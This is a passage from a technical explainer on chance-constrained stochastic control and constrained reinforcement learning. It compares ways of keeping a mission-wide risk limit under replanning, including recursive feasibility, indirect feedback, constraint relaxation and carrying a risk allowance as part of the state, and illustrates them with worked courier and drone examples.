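An agent could avoid the problem by never re-solving, but engineers rarely have that choice, because a full policy for a machine with continuous positions and speeds is usually too hard to compute. They use simplified plans and revise them as measurements come in, an approach called model predictive control. At each step, the controller measures the state, plans a number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. The number of steps it plans ahead is its horizon.

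Besides being too loose after good luck, a limit applied afresh at each replanning step can be impossible to meet after bad luck. A drone with a crash-risk limit of 0.10 may plan well and then meet a gust that carries it to the edge of its corridor, where even the safest manoeuvre has a crash risk of 0.15. If the limit stays at 0.10, the planning problem has no solution and the controller has no action to carry out. Recursive feasibility guarantees that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will also have one at each later step. Wang and Gros point out that a plan can meet the limit from the start and still lead to states where no solution exists.

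*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes two usual ways to handle the risk that the planning problem becomes infeasible. One is to plan for the worst disturbance, which generally works only if disturbances have a known maximum. The other is to let the problem become infeasible and then switch to a recovery procedure, which usually means giving up a strict guarantee.

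Huang and colleagues built a recovery procedure that keeps a safety guarantee during replanning. Their planner subtracts the risk of each action from a running budget and accepts a plan only if the budget also covers an emergency stop after the next action. If the planner later finds no acceptable plan, the truck brakes. In the junction simulation, this method had a collision rate of 0.010, the same as the limit, and a lower average cost than re-solving with a fresh limit. In the proof, a stationary truck counts as safe even if another vehicle drives into it. That assumption may be reasonable in a trailer yard, but an aircraft has no equivalent of stopping.

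Guarantees in this field often cover less than the whole task. A safety theorem in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026), for instance, bounds the probability of any violation over one horizon, provided the controller carries out the whole plan. A controller that replans at every step carries out only the first action of each plan, so a guarantee for its actual behavior requires a proof about the whole sequence of plans.

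### Comparing each new plan with the old one

Wang and Gros obtain such a guarantee by changing what the controller compares a new plan with. Let R<sub>k</sub> be the probability that the rest of the mission stays safe under the original plan, given the state at step k. If harm has already occurred, R<sub>k</sub> is zero. The average of R<sub>k</sub> over everything that might happen is the same at every step:

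$$\mathbb{E}[R_k]=R_0.$$

This follows from the rule that an overall probability is the average of the probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. In the bridge example, R<sub>0</sub> is 0.90. After the bridge, the 8% of couriers that crashed have a remaining safety of zero and the other 92% have a remaining safety of 0.978, which averages to 0.90. Couriers that survive the bridge must therefore be safer than 0.90 for the rest of the trip to make up for those that crashed. When the operator's software gives a survivor a new limit, the courier can reduce its safety from 0.978 to 0.90.

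So Wang and Gros require each new plan to be nearly as safe as the old plan would be from the current state. If π<sup>k</sup> is the plan the controller makes at step k, the rule is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{safe from } s_k\mid\pi^k)\;\ge\;\gamma_k\,\mathbb{P}(\text{safe from } s_k\mid\pi^{k-1}),\qquad 0<\gamma_k\le 1.$$

This gives recursive feasibility, because the old plan always satisfies the rule and the controller can keep it if it finds nothing better. This holds even after very bad luck, because the rule then requires only the little safety that the old plan still offers.

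The safety of the whole mission has a lower bound too. Suppose the first plan is safe with probability at least S<sub>0</sub>, and the mission has N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1. Let M<sub>k</sub> be the safety, calculated from the start, of an agent that re-solves up to and including step k and then follows plan π<sup>k</sup> to the end. M<sub>0</sub> is the safety of the first plan. For later steps,

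$$M_k=\int \mathbb{P}(\text{reach } s_k \text{ safely})\;\mathbb{P}(\text{safe from } s_k\mid\pi^k)\,ds_k,$$

where the first factor is a probability density. By the rule, the second factor is at least γ<sub>k</sub> times what it would be under π<sup>k−1</sup>. If the agent had kept π<sup>k−1</sup>, the integral would be M<sub>k−1</sub>, because both agents behave identically until they reach s<sub>k</sub>. Hence M<sub>k</sub> ≥ γ<sub>k</sub>M<sub>k−1</sub>. Applying this to each step in turn gives

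$$M_{N-1}\;\ge\;S_0\prod_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma_k.$$

M<sub>N−1</sub> is the safety of the agent that re-solves at every step, which is what the operator cares about.

Suppose the first plan has a safety of 0.95, the mission has ten steps, and every γ is 0.99. The agent makes its first plan at step 0 and revises it nine times, so the bound is 0.95 × 0.99<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.868. If every γ is 1, the bound stays at 0.95. Over 100 steps, a γ of 0.99 would allow safety to fall to about 0.35, so long missions need a γ very close to 1. The designer can also start with a safer plan than the operator requires. To guarantee 0.90 over ten steps with γ at 0.99, the first plan needs a safety of about 0.985.

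The same arithmetic shows how much a fresh limit reduces safety. When the courier lowers its safety on the hill from 0.978 to 0.90, it behaves as if γ were 0.92. The safety bound is then 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828, which matches the crash risk of 1 − 0.828 = 0.172.

With γ equal to 1, an agent whose first plan was optimal gains nothing by re-solving, because that plan would already include any better continuation that was equally safe. The weather courier, for example, may take a risk of at most 0.04 in a storm and 0.12 in clear weather, so it goes slowly in the storm and fast in clear weather, as planned. Re-solving helps only if the first plan was an approximation, which is Wang and Gros's reason for doing it.

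In one simulation, a vehicle-like system had to stay inside a rectangle for 11 steps while random disturbances pushed it around. The first plan had to be safe with probability 0.98, and each γ was 0.99, so the guaranteed probability of safety was 0.8863. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe. The gap is large because the controller tests each plan against random disturbance sequences, about 2,500 of them for the first plan, and accepts only a plan that is safe in all of them. The simulation therefore shows that a very cautious controller met its limit, but not how close to the bound a controller would come if it took all the risk it was allowed.

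The rule also requires a measure of how safe the old plan still is. Wang and Gros estimate this at each step by simulating the old plan many times from the current state. These estimates are never exact, and one that is 0.5% too low has the same effect as lowering γ by that proportion. In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) give an exact backward calculation, in which the remaining safety at one step is the average remaining safety at the next, with unsafe states counting as zero. They also call their earlier controller tentative and write that they know of no model predictive controller that explicitly and rigorously guarantees a limit on the whole mission.

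*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) later applied the same idea to stagewise limits. Given the disturbances so far, each new plan must be at least as likely as the old plan to meet the limit at each later step. The old plan again satisfies this requirement, so the replanning problem has a solution. Averaging these probabilities over all possible disturbances shows that the original limits still hold.

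### Indirect feedback

Hewing and colleagues get recursive feasibility without estimating the safety of the old plan by keeping the measured state out of the safety constraints. Their method applies to linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus a random disturbance.

The controller splits the real state x into a nominal state z, which is where the machine would be without disturbances, and an error e:

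$$x_k=z_k+e_k,\qquad z_{k+1}=Az_k+Bv_k,\qquad e_{k+1}=(A+BK)e_k+w_k.$$

The matrices A and B describe the machine, v is the planned input, and K is a fixed correction that pushes the machine back toward its nominal path. The machine receives the input v + Ke, where e is the error. Since v does not appear in the equation for the error, the planner's choices cannot change how large the errors are likely to be.

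Before the task starts, the designer can calculate a region for each step that contains the error between the real and nominal states with the required probability. The planner then has to keep the nominal state far enough inside the safe set that any error in this region leaves the real state safe. If a drone must stay within 10 metres of a beacon and its error is at most 2 metres with probability 0.95, its nominal path must stay within 8 metres of the beacon.

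Suppose the nominal position is 7 metres and a gust has pushed the drone out to 9. A controller that restarted the nominal path from the measured position would start outside the 8-metre boundary and might find no solution. With indirect feedback, the nominal path continues from 7. The measurement affects only the objective that the planner minimises and the fixed correction, which pushes the drone back. If the gust had instead pushed the drone in to 5 metres, the nominal path would still have to stay within 8, so the lucky gust would not allow extra risk.

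Recursive feasibility holds because the controller can drop the first step of its old nominal plan, which it has just carried out, and add a last step that keeps the nominal state inside a suitable final region. This new plan meets all the constraints and doesn't depend on where the disturbance pushed the machine. The probability guarantee holds because re-solving does not affect the distribution of errors. The guarantee applies to each step separately and is calculated from the start of the task.

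Hewing and colleagues simulated a moving object 1,000 times, requiring it to stay within a speed limit with probability at least 0.80 at each step. They also tested the controllers with a wrong model by making the actuators one fifth as strong as the controllers assumed. The violation rates below are for the worst step.

| Controller | Violations, correct model | Cost, correct model | Violations, weak actuators | Cost, weak actuators |
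|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements don't affect the nominal path | 10.3% | 10.41 | 21.7% | 130.10 |
| Indirect feedback | 8.0% | 7.76 | 19.8% | 91.22 |
| Direct feedback | 6.9% | 7.71 | 11.0% | 145.68 |
| Indirect feedback with a penalty for likely violations | Not reported | Not reported | 11.3% | 116.87 |

Direct feedback here means that the controller plans from the measured state when it can and otherwise from the state it predicted a step earlier. With a correct model, indirect feedback has almost the same cost, and its guarantee needs weaker assumptions about the disturbances. With weak actuators, indirect feedback only just stays under the permitted 20%, and the theorem no longer applies because the errors don't follow the distribution the designer calculated. The penalty in the last row makes the planner consider the measured state again when it handles the constraints, but as a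 cost rather than a requirement. This removes much of the extra risk and raises the cost by about 28%.

Later work extends this approach to limits on the whole task. In *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) use recorded disturbances without assuming they follow a known distribution. In one test with 750 recorded sequences, they used 250 to estimate the typical size of the error at each step. For each of the other 500, they divided the error at each step by its typical size and took the largest result. They then set the error regions at roughly the 90th percentile of these values. A new run whose disturbances come from the same source stays inside all the regions at once with probability at least 0.90, so the controller doesn't have to split the limit into a separate allowance for each step.

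Vogel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, with a violation probability of at most 0.10 over 100 steps. With noisy sensors, 99% of 1,000 runs met the limits. The error stayed inside its regions in 92.3% of cases, so the regions were not much larger than necessary. More runs than that met the limits because the pendulum's target was well away from the boundary. In a separate test with exact measurements, re-solving reduced the average cost by only 1.9% compared with a plan the controller computed once at the start, so an agent that never re-solved would have performed almost as well on this task.

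Other extensions relax the assumptions about the system. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, prove recursive feasibility and satisfaction of the chance constraints for nonlinear systems with unbounded disturbances. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) shows that, with its own controller, the planning problem has a solution at every later step if it has one for the average starting state.

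### When no plan meets the limit

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to this whole family of methods. They compare a controller that plans from a predicted state to a driver with a flat tire. The driver may have had good reason to think a flat unlikely before the trip, but that doesn't help once the tire is flat. They also consider the methods inconsistent, because they require the real starting state to be feasible but later accept a real state from which the same problem would have no solution.

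The objection doesn't refute the theorems. A guarantee of 0.90 from the start allows for some runs that go badly, so a puncture in one of them doesn't make it false. Indirect feedback also takes some account of the puncture, since the measured state still affects the cost and the correction. But once a driver has a flat tire, the guarantee gives no assurance about the rest of the trip. The disagreement over Haviv's example is similar, since the limit there can apply either to all runs from the start or to what happens from the current point on.

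Fiacchini and colleagues choose the second reading. Their controller always plans from the measured state x<sub>k</sub>. If no plan meets the limit, it enlarges the safe set X by a factor γ, which has nothing to do with the γ of Wang and Gros:

$$\mathbb{P}(x_{k+\ell}\in\gamma X\mid x_k)\ge 1-\varepsilon,\qquad\gamma\ge 1,$$

for each step ℓ of the plan. The inputs have a limit of the same kind, with their own factor. The cost includes a large penalty on the larger of the two enlargements, so the controller relaxes the limits as little as it can. Since it can always enlarge the sets further, the problem always has a solution. Under conditions on the system and the disturbances, they prove that the expected enlargement falls to zero over time. They also mention another option, which is to leave the safe set alone and accept a higher probability of leaving it. The choice matters in practice: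 a slightly higher speed may be acceptable for a few seconds, but a slightly wider road is no use to a car beside a cliff.

They simulated an object with limits on its position, speed and control input, starting at the edge of the permitted region. The standard method they used for comparison had no solution there. Their own controller did, and its behavior depended on how it treated the first input:

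| Treatment of the first input | When the state was back inside its limits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | From the first step, in all runs | 9,999 |
| Limit enlarged if necessary | By the third step, in 97% of runs | 11,552 |
| Strict limit | By the fifth step, in 97% of runs | 15,460 |

The version with no limit on the first input recovered fastest because it used a larger input than the limit allowed. Relaxation therefore lets the designer decide which limit the machine breaks and for how long, but it doesn't remove the violation.

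They also compared average costs from starting points where both methods had a solution. Far from the boundary, the costs were nearly the same, at 2,951 for the new method and 2,956 for the standard one. Close to the boundary, the new method's cost was about 23% lower, at 8,584 compared with 11,085. The new method had no limit on the first input in these runs, and the paper reports no violation rates for this comparison, so it doesn't establish that the new method was as safe as the standard one.

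Minimal relaxation can also weaken the guarantee calculated from the start. Suppose that bad luck leaves 5% of runs in a state where the best plan has a violation probability of 0.50 at some step, and that the controller lets all other runs use the full 0.10 limit. The overall probability is then 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.12. A plan made at the start would have held the other runs to about 0.079 to keep the overall probability at 0.10. A controller that relaxes the limit after bad luck but never tightens it after good luck can't compensate in this way. Fiacchini and colleagues prove that their controller meets the relaxed limits, which is a weaker guarantee than meeting the original ones. They leave limits on a whole mission for future work.

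Another option is to set reward aside when no plan complies. The navigation method in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) switches to the lowest-risk mode available if none fits the risk budget. It also enforces a minimum time between replans, which limits how often the robot can change modes. The robot always has a mode to follow, but the fallback doesn't limit how risky that mode can be.

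## Carrying the remaining risk allowance as part of the state

An agent that re-solves its problem needs to know how much of its limit is left. A designer can provide this through state augmentation, which means adding a record to what the agent treats as its current situation. The agent can keep track of the harm it has done so far, of whether anything has gone wrong yet, or of its risk allowance, which is the risk it may still take in the branch it has reached. For the courier, these records have the following values:

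| Record | In a storm | In clear weather | After surviving the icy bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any violation yet? | No | No | No |
| Risk allowance | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.0217 |

The entries within each of the first two rows are identical, so a courier with only those records has no reason to use anything other than 0.10 when it re-solves. It therefore abandons its plan in all three situations, as before. Both records describe only what has happened to this courier, but a limit on probability also covers the couriers that met different weather or crashed on the bridge, and only the risk allowance takes them into account.

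### Harm so far and violation flags

When a limit must hold on every path, like the infusion pump's daily maximum, the agent only needs to record the harm so far. The pump subtracts the amount it has already given from the maximum. It doesn't need to account for what it would have done after other readings, because each of those paths must stay within the maximum by itself.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) points out that subtracting past costs from a limit on expected cost works only if outcomes are deterministic. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and an action costs nothing now. It leads with equal probability to a good state, where the agent can avoid all further cost, or to a bad state, where it will incur at least 0.18. The expected cost can be as low as 0.09, so the action is acceptable. But because the action itself cost nothing, the remaining allowance is still 0.10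 in both states. No continuation from the bad state stays within that allowance, and in the good state the agent may use all of it. Even if the agent keeps its cost in the bad state to 0.18, the expected cost can then reach 0.14, which exceeds the limit.

A violation flag is a single bit that records whether the agent has already violated a safety constraint. Adding it to the state turns a joint chance constraint into a limit on expected cost. Dynamic programming then works again once the designer adds a penalty for risk to the objective. But the flag doesn't show how much of the risk allowance is left, because it has the same value for every agent that has avoided harm so far. The limit is also still an average over branches.

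### Choosing an allowance for each branch

Chow and Pavone let the agent divide up the limit as part of its plan. Let V<sub>t</sub>(s, b) be the best expected reward from step t onward in state s with a risk allowance of b, and let m<sub>t</sub>(s) be the lowest expected harm that any policy can achieve from there. For a limit on expected harm, their recursion is

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_{a,\,b'}\left\{r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s',b'(s'))\mid s,a\right]\right\}$$

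subject to

$$c(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[b'(s')\mid s,a\right]\le b,\qquad b'(s')\ge m_{t+1}(s').$$

At each step, the agent chooses an action a and a function b′ that assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The first condition requires the harm from this step plus the average of the new allowances to fit within the current allowance. The second rules out allowances that no plan could meet. If a gust might leave a drone with a crash risk of at least 0.15 whatever it does next, the plan must give that state an allowance of at least 0.15. The recursion therefore guarantees recursive feasibility as long as the model is correct.

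Carrying the allowance also makes re-solving consistent. When the agent reaches s′, it looks for the best plan with an allowance of b′(s′). It already solved this problem when it calculated the value of s′, so the rest of the old plan is still optimal.

The courier first works out its best speed for every possible allowance:

| Weather | Allowance | Best speed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | From 0.04 to just under 0.09 | Slow | 4 |
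| Storm | 0.09 or more | Fast | 6 |
| Clear | From 0.02 to just under 0.12 | Slow | 4 |
| Clear | 0.12 or more | Fast | 10 |

Before the weather is known, the two allowances must average 0.10 or less, so they can add up to 0.20 at most. Going fast in both kinds of weather would take 0.21, so the best plan is still to go fast only in clear weather, which takes 0.16. The courier can give itself 0.08 for a storm and 0.12 for clear weather. When it re-solves after seeing the weather, it keeps to its plan in both cases, because 0.08 is too little to go fast in a storm and 0.12 is just enough to go fast in clear weather.

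Other pairs of allowances also work, because the plan's total risk is only 0.08, which leaves 0.02 unused. If the courier may randomise, the plan uses all the permitted risk, and 0.08 and 0.12 are the only allowances that work. In a storm, the courier has an allowance of 0.08 and goes fast with probability 0.8, as it planned at the start.

Chow and Pavone also give a formula for updating the allowance. If R(s) is the risk that the plan still carries from state s, the new allowance is

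$$b_{t+1}=b_t+R(s_{t+1})-R(s_t).$$

If the courier doesn't randomise, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.06 in a storm and 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.14 in clear weather. These average 0.10, unlike the residual limits of Chong and colleagues, which count the unused 0.02 twice. The agent must already know its best plan to apply the formula, so the formula can be used to maintain the record but not to find the plan.

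Their worked example contains a mistake. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, then chooses to squander or save, and the overall probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 0.3:

| Outcome | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

Chow and Pavone conclude that the person should save in both cases, for an expected satisfaction of 12. But squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives an expected satisfaction of 14, and its bankruptcy risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 is within the limit. A naive agent would save in both cases if it re-solved after the draw with a fresh limit of 0.3. The recursion itself gives the better plan, with an allowance of 1 after a win, which permits certain bankruptcy, and about 0.22 after a loss.

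Chow and Pavone prove the recursion for a family of risk measures that can replace the expectation in the first condition. If the designer uses the worst case instead of the average, every possible next state gets an allowance of at most b − c(s, a). The pump follows the same rule when it subtracts what it has already given, so a hard budget is a special case in which the harm so far is enough to determine the allowance.

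### Using the whole probability distribution as the state

Carpentier and colleagues trace the inconsistency to the probability distribution over states, and they restore consistency by treating that distribution as the state. Once the agent has fixed its policy, the distribution changes in a completely predictable way from step to step, even though each run depends on chance. The problem is then deterministic, so the agent always reaches the state it planned to reach.

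Let μ be the distribution and φ a rule that picks an action for every state. In terms of reward, Bellman's equation becomes

$$V_t(\mu)=\max_{\varphi}\left\{\sum_s \mu(s)\,r(s,\varphi(s))+V_{t+1}(\mu^{\varphi})\right\},$$

where μ<sup>φ</sup> is the distribution one step later. At the end of the task, the value is zero if the distribution satisfies the limit and minus infinity if it doesn't.

A courier that re-solves in this way under a clear sky still gives the storm a probability of one half. It solves the same problem as before, finding the best speeds for both kinds of weather, and uses the observation only to choose the speed for clear weather.

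Planning over probability distributions of states is rarely practical. With ten states and probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are about 4.3 trillion possible distributions. Tracking the current state and the remaining risk allowance, also in steps of 0.01, reduces this to 1,010 combinations. The allowance can replace the full distribution because the other branches affect the current one only through the share of the limit they leave for it.

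### A limit on ever going wrong

Some tasks have no last step at which to check a violation flag. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, handle such tasks with a second record. Their flag ξ<sub>t</sub> is 1 as long as every state so far has been safe, and 0 from the first violation onward. The new record, ψ<sub>t</sub> = ξ<sub>t−1</sub> − ξ<sub>t</sub>, is 1 at the step of the first violation and 0 at all other steps. As in a task that ends, the expected total of this record equals the probability of harm:

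$$\mathbb{P}(\text{a violation at any time})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[\psi_t].$$

A third record holds the current discount factor, because the controller discounts later running costs but gives late and early violations equal weight.

Under common assumptions, no policy can meet a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe region. Cordiano and colleagues show that a policy can meet such a limit, even when disturbances have no upper bound, if their effect fades quickly enough. Suppose a machine's squared distance from its target starts at 4 and halves on average at each step, and the machine is outside the safe region only if that squared distance is at least 100. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being outside at step t is at most 4 × 0.5<sup>t</sup>/100. These bounds add up to 0.08 over all steps, so the probability of ever leaving is at most 0.08, which satisfies a limit of 0.10.

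To find the best policy, Cordiano and colleagues put a price λ on the first violation. If ε is the limit, ℓ the running cost and γ the discount factor, the lowest achievable cost equals

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\gamma^{t}\ell_t+\lambda\psi_t\right)\right]-\lambda\varepsilon\right\}.$$

This property, called strong duality, means that replacing the limit with the right penalty on risk leaves the lowest achievable cost unchanged. The proof relies on the agent being able to toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. The cost and risk of the mixture are then averages of those of the two policies, so the lowest cost is a convex function of the limit. The proof also requires that the limit could be tightened somewhat without making the task impossible. Their algorithm raises the penalty when the resulting policy is too risky and lowers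 it when the policy's risk is below the limit.

Cordiano and colleagues calculate the risk penalty once, for the starting state, and the controller uses it for the rest of the run. This keeps the plan consistent, as any fixed penalty would. If the controller recalculated the penalty in a later state using the original limit, the flag would still show that nothing had gone wrong, and the new penalty could lead to a different plan.

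Cordiano and colleagues also state that the algorithm converges to a policy that is optimal, meets the limit and never randomises. Their proof assumes that the risks of successive policies converge, but for the courier they don't. When the penalty on risk is below 40, the best policy is to go fast in all weather, with a risk of 0.105, so the algorithm raises the penalty. Above 40, the best policy is to go slow in storms, with a risk of 0.08, so the algorithm lowers it. The penalty converges to 40, but the policy keeps switching between the two. At exactly 40 the two policies tie, and the optimum under the limit is a random mixture of them. A designer who uses this method should therefore check the risk of the final policy directly.

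In a simulation, a vehicle had to drive around a rectangular obstacle with a collision probability of at most 0.10. Neural networks learned the values of the augmented states in advance. From one starting point, the vehicle using these networks hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, and its average cost was 528. A model predictive controller that planned against 25 random disturbance sequences had a collision rate of 17% and a cost of 672. That controller had at most 10 seconds per decision and often ran out of time near the obstacle, so a faster computer might have narrowed the gap.

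Cordiano and colleagues then tested 185 starting points with 500 runs each. The collision rate was within the limit for 168 of them, between 0.10 and 0.20 for 11, and above 0.20 for 6, with a maximum of about 0.71. The theorem assumes exact values, and they attribute the rates above the limit to approximation errors and limited training data.

With a flag, the best policy also ignores safety once the vehicle has hit the obstacle, because further contact adds nothing to the probability that something goes wrong. In the simulations, the vehicle then continued along the path that best met its other objectives. An operator may not want this behavior, and if repeated contact does more damage than a single contact, the designer should limit the number of unsafe steps instead.

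### Sauté RL and hard budgets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. An agent that learns which actions are good for a given state can do the same for a state with an extra record. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the remaining safety budget z. The budget starts at the limit and falls with every cost. In the form that Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give, the agent then learns from a reshaped reward:

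$$\tilde r(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)&\text{if } z\ge 0,\\ -\infty&\text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

No amount of ordinary reward can make up for overspending, so the best policy stays within its budget on every path if it can. This suits almost-sure limits like the pump's but not the courier's limit, because a single crash counts as 1 against a budget of 0.10. Every speed has some crash risk, so all four policies have an expected reward of minus infinity.

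Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the infinite penalty with a limit on the expected amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. If C is the total cost and B the budget, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-B,\,0)\right]\le 0,$$

with a small tolerance in practice. A run that stays below the budget can't make up for one that goes over. The agent carries the cost it has actually incurred and learns a price for the excess. Because the budget is part of the starting state, an operator can change it after training.

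They tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. It earned more reward than the older methods, including Sauté RL, in all sixteen navigation tasks. In one of these, a car-like robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. With a budget of 25, the results were:

| What the agent limits | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
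|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The version that limits the average cost meets the benchmark's limit, but more than a third of its episodes exceed 25. Limiting the excess removes most of those episodes and lowers the reward by only about 2%. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation. An earlier result shows that dynamic programming can solve the problem for a fixed penalty weight, but they have not proved that the trained agent meets its limit.

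### Budgets for expected and long-run costs

Brahmanage and Kumar do have a proof for a limit on expected discounted cost. Their method first learns, without regard to reward, the lowest expected cost m(s) that is achievable from each state, and the lowest expected cost q(s, a) after each action. The agent may take an action only if q(s, a) is no more than its current budget b. After the action, the budget becomes

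$$b'=m(s')+\frac{b-q(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Each possible next state receives the minimum risk allowance it needs, plus the same extra amount if there is allowance to spare. In the example with the good and bad states, the spare amount is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. Without discounting, the good state gets 0.01 and the bad state gets 0.19, which average 0.10. By the theorem, a policy that takes only permitted actions always has another permitted action available and meets the original limit, provided that at least one policy could meet it.

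This is Chow and Pavone's first condition with a fixed rule for dividing the limit. A fixed rule is easier to compute than the best division, but it can lead to a worse plan. The courier's lowest possible risks are 0.04 in a storm and 0.02 in clear weather, with an average of 0.03. That leaves 0.07 of the limit, which the rule adds to each minimum, so the courier is allowed a risk of 0.11 in a storm and 0.09 in clear weather. It goes fast in the storm and slow in clear weather, as it did when it re-solved with a fresh limit, and earns 5 instead of 7. The budget rule makes the agent consistent and safe, but here it commits the agent to the worse plan from the start. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their restriction can be stricter than the original limit.

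They trained agents on recorded data for 38 benchmark tasks. With costs scaled so that the limit is 1, the agents' average costs were 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three groups of tasks. Only one of the four methods they compared in detail also averaged below 1 in every group, and it earned less reward in each. The theorem doesn't fully cover these agents, because they estimate m and q from data. The training data also contain only permitted actions, but nothing blocks a forbidden action when the agent runs.

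Yu and colleagues study tasks that continue indefinitely, with a limit on the long-run average cost. Their agent adds any cost above the permitted rate to a record z and subtracts any cost below it. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r=r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where z′ is the next value of the record. The function Φ is zero for negative z, then rises slowly as a quadratic curve, and finally becomes a straight line. In effect, the price of harm rises with the harm the agent has accumulated, up to a maximum. The intermediate Φ terms cancel when the rewards are added up, so over the whole run the agent pays only for the excess it ends with.

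After T steps, both the total excess cost and the reward lost compared with the best policy grow roughly in proportion to the square root of T, with high probability. Running the agent 100 times longer makes the bound on the total excess about 10 times larger, so the bound on the excess per step falls by a factor of about 10. The theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states in which the agent can always get from any state that matters to any other, so it doesn't apply to a robot that can crash and never recover. It also doesn't limit how the excess is spread over time.

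### Chance limits on the total cost

The limit in Lu and Yi (2026), *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, combines a budget with a probability. The total discounted cost must stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. Their agent carries a rounded version of the remaining cost budget, which makes it possible to calculate the probability of overspending by working backward:

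$$q_t(s,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[q_{t+1}(s',\,b-w)\mid s,a\right].$$

Here w is the rounded cost of the planned action a, and q is 1 once the budget is below zero. The agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so the method uses the worst ones compatible with its samples. The result, which Lu and Yi call a certificate, is at least as high as the true probability of overspending, for every policy at once.

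With enough samples, the method returns a policy that meets the original chance constraint and earns nearly as much as any policy in its search set that meets the rounded limit with a margin ρ. Halving ρ roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to establish safety. The theorem assumes a solver for the planning problem, and Lu and Yi don't claim that such a solver can be fast.

Their guarantee applies to a policy the agent computes once. If the agent re-solves partway through, it can read how much of d is left from the remaining cost budget, but not how much of δ. An agent could track d correctly and still give itself a fresh 5% chance of overspending at every step. The exact value of q under the current plan would supply the missing number, because q is the plan's remaining risk of overspending from the current state and budget.

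### The price of a larger state

An extra record multiplies the number of situations the agent has to plan for. In Lu and Yi's theorem, the rounding step is at most (1 − γ)/128. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost budget of 5, that gives about 64,000 budget values at each of about 1,400 time steps, or about 90 million combinations for every ordinary state. The grid of Yu and colleagues has about 4T<sup>3/2</sup> values, or roughly 23 million for the 32,000 steps of their simulations. Keeping a separate record for each kind of harm multiplies these numbers again.

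Coarser rounding saves computation but can make a safe plan look unsafe. Lu and Yi round budgets down and costs up so that rounding never makes an unsafe plan look safe. With a rounding step of 0.01, a cost of 0.001 counts as 0.01. If an agent incurs this cost at every step, its true discounted total is at most 0.1. But the rounded costs add up to 9.22 over the 922 steps that the test would cover, so the agent fails against a budget of 5.

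Neural networks don't need the grid, but they work poorly when the record varies over a wide range. To account for discounting, the usual update divides the record by the discount factor at every step. With a factor of 0.99, a cost from 500 steps ago has been multiplied by about 152. Moghimi and Ávila Pires got much better results by leaving out the division, although the theory they build on includes it.

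The agent also needs a correct model to divide its limit between branches. Suppose the courier believes storms and clear weather are equally likely, but only 20% of days are stormy. Its allowances of 0.08 and 0.12 then average 0.112 instead of 0.10. If it keeps to its plan of going slow in storms and fast in clear weather, its crash risk is 0.104. The courier stays within its allowance on every trip, so the error doesn't show up in the record.

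Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, account for such errors by assuming that an opponent picks the transition probabilities from a range around the simulator's. The opponent can choose again at every step, so it can respond to the agent's remaining risk allowance. A policy that exactly meets its limit against one fixed set of wrong probabilities can break it when the errors depend on the history. With enough samples, their method exceeds the worst-case limit by no more than a chosen amount. However, they compare its reward only with that of policies that meet the limit on every path the opponent can produce. The agent largely gives up the advantage of an average limit, which lets caution in one branch offset risk in another.

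Finally, the record has to last as long as the task. Yu and colleagues' algorithm divides a continuing task into episodes for planning and carries the record from each episode to the next. If the courier's software restarts after the bridge and loads the default value of 0.10 instead of the remaining allowance of 0.0217, the total risk is again 0.172. The same happens if a second robot takes over the parcel there with only the original instructions.

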